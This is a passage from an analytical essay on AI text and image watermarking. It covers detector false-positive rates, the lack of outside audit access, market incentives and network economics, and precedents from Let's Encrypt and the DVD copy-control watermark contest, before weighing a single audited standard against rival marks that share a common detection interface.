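The last row is the most worrying. The trained detector has no formula for its threshold, so the team set it using a sample of ordinary web pages. The detector worked well on other web pages, but on Python code every key did badly, and the average key wrongly flagged more than a third of the unmarked samples. A university that checked programming homework this way would accuse a large share of its honest students. Dao and colleagues suspect that Google uses this detector but can't confirm it, and a company could calibrate it on a wider range of text.

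The stricter threshold in the last column cuts the permitted error rate from 1% to 0.0025%. If the average over all keys is 0.0025%, at most one key in 200 can be bad, meaning its error rate is above 0.5%, because a larger share would push the average above 0.0025%. The chance of drawing a bad key and the error rate of a good one are then each at most 0.5%, so they add up to at most 1%. In the tests, the stricter threshold removed every bad key, but missed marks rose modestly on long texts and more on short texts.

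Adam Block, one of the four researchers, helped invent GaussMark, another watermark in the test. GaussMark had the largest share of bad keys under the ordinary threshold, 17.1%, so he didn't benefit from the ranking.

### What buyers can see

Dao and colleagues had to rebuild textGrain because OpenAI doesn't release its detector. Nemecek and colleagues also ran into a lack of access when they sorted 12 disputed statements about text watermarks by the evidence that would settle them. Outsiders could test only one of the 12 on a company's actual product. That statement, Anthropic's assurance that its watermark adds no hidden characters and uses no extra tokens, held up.

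Anthropic says its mark can't be traced to a user. A company that gave each customer a different key could trace a text to a customer by checking which key matched. The text would look the same to an outsider, so only an auditor with access to the company's keys could confirm that the company isn't doing this.

Nemecek and colleagues could still test the published version of SynthID-Text on two open-weight models. On prose, the watermark changed the output no more than rerunning the model with a different random seed. On programming problems, one model's share of correct answers fell from 63.8% to 60.7%, while the other's barely changed. Their simple detector found only 39% of watermarked prose passages at 200 tokens and 56% to 59% at 400, and it did little better than chance on code. These rates are far below the one Dao and colleagues found for SynthID-Text, partly because the passages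 were shorter, so a buyer can learn little from a single figure.

### Who chooses the mark and who benefits

When Anthropic announced its watermark in August, some customers responded by cancelling their subscriptions, not by looking for a better watermark. Within a week, a program that claimed to remove the mark received more than ten thousand stars, GitHub's form of endorsement, although nobody had published evidence that it worked. OpenAI's 2023 survey of ChatGPT users had also suggested that watermarking would put some users off.

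*LLM Watermarking as Big Data Provenance* (2026) attributes this to a split between those who pay for a mark and those who benefit from checking it. A chatbot's customer chooses the product and may even prefer a mark that fails, while the teacher or editor who later receives the text has no say.

Under these conditions, a company gains far more from announcing a watermark than from making it good. *Watermarking Without Standards Is Not AI Governance* (2025) describes how companies can improve their reputations by announcing a watermark without disclosing technical details or letting anyone verify the result. A thorough public system costs more, and outsiders can see its faults.

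*From Forensics to Ecosystems* (2026) suggests easing the conflict by using watermarks to measure how much AI content is circulating rather than to identify individual texts. Employees whose company buys an AI service would then have less reason to object to watermarks, since nobody would use them to watch employees. This doesn't help an editor assess a suspicious document, and the paper acknowledges that AI providers still have little motive to produce evidence that their tools made misleading content.

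### What economic models predict

Michael Katz and Carl Shapiro showed in 1985 that when a product becomes more useful as more people adopt it, firms with large networks tend to resist making their products compatible with others, even when compatibility would benefit society. Firms with small networks tend to favour it. By this reasoning, Google has more to gain from persuading rivals to adopt SynthID than from making its detector read their watermarks, while a small vendor such as Imatag would want a detector that reads everyone's.

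Joseph Farrell and Garth Saloner found that an industry can get stuck with an inferior standard when firms are unsure of one another's intentions. Each would move to the better standard if the others did, but fears moving alone. The risk is considerable for watermarks, because a company can't change the marks in pictures already online.

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a company that supplies a language model to several competing firms. The firms might be travel agencies whose chatbot sometimes gives customers wrong legal advice about cancellations. Such accidents cost the agencies money through fines or lost reputation, and both the agencies and the supplier can pay for training that makes accidents rarer.

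Competition generally makes the agencies spend more on safety than would maximise their combined profit, and Tsoy's formula shows why. Suppose two agencies sell similar services (0.8 on a scale where 1 means identical), and each sale costs them half the highest price a customer would pay. If training reduces one agency's accidents and lowers its cost to 40% of that price, its profit rises by 78% before the cost of the training, and its rival's falls by 25%. The agency ignores its rival's loss, so it spends more than a single owner of both would. The supplier may spend too little, because it receives only part of the gain its spending brings the agencies.

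The result depends on the agencies paying for their own accidents, and that assumption doesn't fit provenance tools. When an unmarked fake misleads someone, the viewer suffers the harm, and the picture is hard to trace to the generator that made it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes this as a market failure, because companies have less reason to prevent harm that is spread out, delayed or hard to trace. Competition then gives them little reason to improve a mark, but a legal minimum would. It raises safety spending in Tsoy's model, although a strict minimum also reduces profits and might drive the supplier out of the market.

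### The cost of separate detectors

Even if every company built an excellent text watermark, an editor who doesn't know which chatbot might have written a text would have to run it through each company's detector, a problem no company could solve alone. If each wrongly flags 1% of unmarked texts and the detectors' errors are unrelated, the chance of at least one false alarm from n detectors is 1 − 0.99ⁿ.

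| Detectors | Chance of at least one false alarm | Human-written texts flagged, per 1,000 | Rate each detector needs for 1% overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 10 | 1.00% |
| 3 | 3.0% | 30 | 0.33% |
| 5 | 4.9% | 49 | 0.20% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 96 | 0.10% |

If ten detectors each wrongly flag 1% of honest writers, nearly one honest writer in ten would get a false alarm from at least one of them, though each company could truthfully advertise a 1% false alarm rate. One badly calibrated detector makes this much worse. If one of three detectors wrongly flags a third of honest student programs and the other two wrongly flag 1% each, about 35% of those programs get at least one false alarm.

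The editor can avoid the extra false alarms only if each detector uses a stricter threshold, as in the last column, but then the detectors miss more marked texts. A website that passed the text to all ten detectors would save time but wouldn't reduce false alarms, because it would still be running ten tests. To set a sensible joint threshold, it would need a score from each detector. Nemecek and colleagues say that existing detectors compute a score internally but that their public versions give only a verdict.

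If all ten companies used the same mark, only one test would be needed. Images are closer to this than text, because Google's detector already covers images from several companies that use SynthID.

### Three kinds of rivalry and their results

Incumbents have begun to share a watermark for images but have kept separate ones for text. OpenAI was the first major rival to put Google's SynthID into its images, The Next Web reported in *OpenAI adopts C2PA standard and Google’s SynthID*. The mark now reaches more images, but Google has lost a potential competitor in image watermarking. In text, each company kept its own key and detector, which makes the marks harder to check as a group, but the methods improved. Kirchenbauer's early scheme had bad keys about three times as often as textGrain or SynthID-Text's simple detector. Dao and colleagues trace much of the difference to the number of preceding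 tokens that determine the secret choice, which is one in the early scheme and four in the newer ones. With only one, common pairs of words can repeatedly match an unlucky key.

Incumbents and independent builders rarely compete for the same users. When they do, the incumbent often gives its tool away, as Adobe does with signing code and Meta does with watermarks. This has made basic tools cheap and pushed independents towards customers with specialized needs, such as the insurers that use Truepic and the companies that trace leaks with Imatag's watermarks. There is little evidence that competition has made the tools better. Google's large comparison of image watermarks included no commercial watermark from a specialist vendor, so it can't show whether Imatag's or Digimarc's would beat SynthID.

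Independent scrutiny has the clearest record of improving tools, although most of the people doing it aren't selling anything. Nikon, C2PA and Google all made changes after outsiders such as Horshack, Golaszewski and colleagues, and Full Fact reported faults. In each case the tool's owner decided whether to act, so scrutiny works better when someone can require a fix. Young and colleagues want C2PA's steering committee to review criticism from researchers, civil society groups and the public. That would help, but the committee could still ignore the criticism.

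### Web certificates before and after Let's Encrypt

Web certificates are the most encouraging precedent for an independent builder. A certificate lets a browser confirm it has reached the right website and then encrypt the connection, shown as HTTPS in the address. In 2015 the five largest sellers charged an average of $178 a year for the simplest kind, and installing one often took an administrator more than an hour. Between 55% and 70% of page loads were still unencrypted.

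Let's Encrypt, a non-profit certificate issuer, opened to the public in December 2015 with free certificates that software could request, install and renew automatically. *Let's Encrypt* (Aas, Barnes and colleagues, 2019) reports that by January 2019 the issuer had issued 538 million certificates and had more in use than all other issuers combined. ISRG (2019), which runs Let's Encrypt, says encrypted page loads rose from 39% to over 80% worldwide in four years. Many of the paper's authors founded or work for Let's Encrypt, but they use outside data, including telemetry from Google's browser. They can't completely separate the issuer's effect from other changes, such as new browser warnings about unencrypted sites.

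By 2019 the same five incumbents charged an average of $185, and none had lowered its price. Instead, competition led websites to switch issuers. Of the consistently popular sites that used Let's Encrypt in 2019, three quarters had previously used another issuer's certificate. Switching was easy because browsers treated all simple certificates alike, so website owners had only price and effort to consider.

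Let's Encrypt was independent of certificate sellers but relied on large companies for money. Its first financial commitments came from the network companies Akamai and Cisco, Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. Corporate sponsors provided 83% of its money in 2018, when it spent about $3 million, according to Aas and colleagues. It also needed help from an established certificate issuer to get started. The makers of browsers and operating systems keep their own lists of trusted issuers and have removed some for breaking the rules, according to the magazine Increment. Getting onto every list would have taken years, so Let's Encrypt arranged for an existing issuer, IdenTrust, to vouch for its certificates. The major browsers and platforms did not all trust Let's Encrypt directly until August 2018.

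C2PA's certificates already have a similar newcomer's offer in SSL's free certificates, but the comparison breaks down in several places:

- Software can test whether someone controls a web domain in seconds. It can't test whether a camera or editing program records its history honestly, so C2PA's conformance programme needs people to read documents.
- A website owner loses visitors if the certificate fails, because the browser displays a warning. A photographer whose manifest disappears may never find out.
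- Browsers can warn about unencrypted sites because nearly every site can get a free certificate. A similar warning on unsigned pictures would discredit everyone with an older camera.
- Let's Encrypt used a certificate format that every browser already read. It competed within a shared standard, whereas SynthID, textGrain and SEAL each have a format of their own.

Price and security also improved by different routes. Aas and colleagues credit Let's Encrypt with only an indirect effect on security, because browsers accept certificates from every issuer on their lists and an attacker therefore needs only the weakest one. Browser makers and security advocates raised the standard by tightening requirements for issuers and promoting public certificate logs. Outside researchers found weaknesses in the protocol that Let's Encrypt uses to issue certificates, and the next version included changes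 based on their advice.

### The DVD watermark that nobody chose

In 1997 an industry working group invited proposals for a hidden mark that would tell DVD recorders whether they could copy a film. Tech Monitor reported that eleven companies responded. By 1999 two alliances remained, Galaxy (Hitachi, IBM, NEC, Pioneer and Sony) and Millennium (Philips, Macrovision and Digimarc).

This contest had a common list of requirements and a common test, which today's rivalry lacks. Evaluators examined whether viewers could see each mark, how well it withstood conversion and hacking, how often it gave false alarms and what the detector would cost. Both marks passed, according to Widescreen Review's *Galaxy And Millennium Groups Agree To Combine Efforts* (2001). *Video Watermark*, an insider's account from Pioneer by Iwamura, Sugaya and colleagues, reports that the evaluation found no clear winner,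 that patent questions remained unsettled, and that the body in charge then stopped the selection.

The rivals negotiated for more than a year and in April 2001 announced that seven of the eight companies would combine their technology in a single proposal. The DVD Copy Control Association, which licensed the discs' encryption, had set a target of September 2001 for a decision. But DVD CCA's *News Archive* records that the board's term ended in July 2002 without a choice and that the association asked for proposals again in October 2005. The archive runs to August 2009 and mentions no selection.

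One obstacle that better technology couldn't remove was cost, because film studios would gain from the mark but electronics makers would have to build the detectors. CDRinfo's *Industry blamed for missing content-protection deadline* reports that some studios wanted a law requiring a detector in every chip that converts between analogue and digital signals. Chip and electronics makers objected to the cost on cheap products, and Intel and others proposed letting each manufacturer decide. Social networks now face a similar problem, since they would have to pay to preserve and show marks that mainly benefit viewers.

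The case also shows how strict the limit on false positives can be when mistakes annoy paying customers. The combined DVD mark was meant to raise fewer than one false alarm per trillion checks, according to Iwamura and colleagues, because a recorder that wrongly refused to copy a home video would bring complaints and returns. By contrast, a text detector that wrongly flags 1% of essays mostly harms people who aren't its owner's customers.

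DVD buyers had a reason to prefer a recorder without a detector, but readers have no reason to avoid a provenance checker. Today's detectors are also software, which companies can update without replacing hardware. European law now requires marks, and Google could put SynthID into its own images without a committee's approval. Disagreement on the scale of the DVD contest would therefore not stop companies from marking content, though it could still stop them from agreeing on a common way to read the marks.

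### One shared standard or several rivals

The best argument for a single standard with outside audits is that the people who benefit from a mark can't choose or test it themselves, but an auditor could do both for them. Nemecek and colleagues say this would require each company to release matched outputs with and without its watermark, a detector that reports scores, and the settings it uses. Accredited auditors would examine the company's keys and error rates under one test protocol, and people could dispute a match without relying on the company that made it. Dao and colleagues would add the false-positive rate for the key actually in use, measured on several kinds of text. The AI Act allows the European Commission to make common rules binding if the voluntary code proves inadequate, so this wouldn't depend on companies volunteering.

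Incumbents could capture an audited standard, because they have the staff to sit on committees and would have a strong say in what the auditors test. A standard can also preserve early mistakes. For example, C2PA's revocation checks have stayed optional through several versions of its specification.

Supporters of having several rival tools can point out that nobody yet knows which design is best, and that a universal mark gives attackers a single target. DVD encryption, for example, depended on secrets that every player maker had to protect, and Iwamura and colleagues describe how one maker's software failed to protect them. A program that unlocked the discs soon spread online. If an attacker learned to remove or forge SynthID reliably, it would harm every company that uses it. Rivals also have a motive to look for one another's faults, as Krawetz, the creator of SEAL, did with C2PA.

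This argument supports having several marks but not several unconnected detectors. Companies can compete over how to hide a signal and still agree on how anyone can check for it, much as certificate issuers competed while every browser read the same format. Nemecek and colleagues propose this for text, with each company keeping its own method and keys behind a common interface. I expect this arrangement to give most of the benefits of both approaches, provided that outsiders audit the detection results.

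Signatories of the Code of Practice must connect their detectors by February 2027. The information they agree to exchange will matter more than whether they meet the deadline. If companies share only a yes or no, whoever runs the exchange can't set a joint threshold, and an honest writer checked against ten detectors still has a 9.6% chance of a false alarm.
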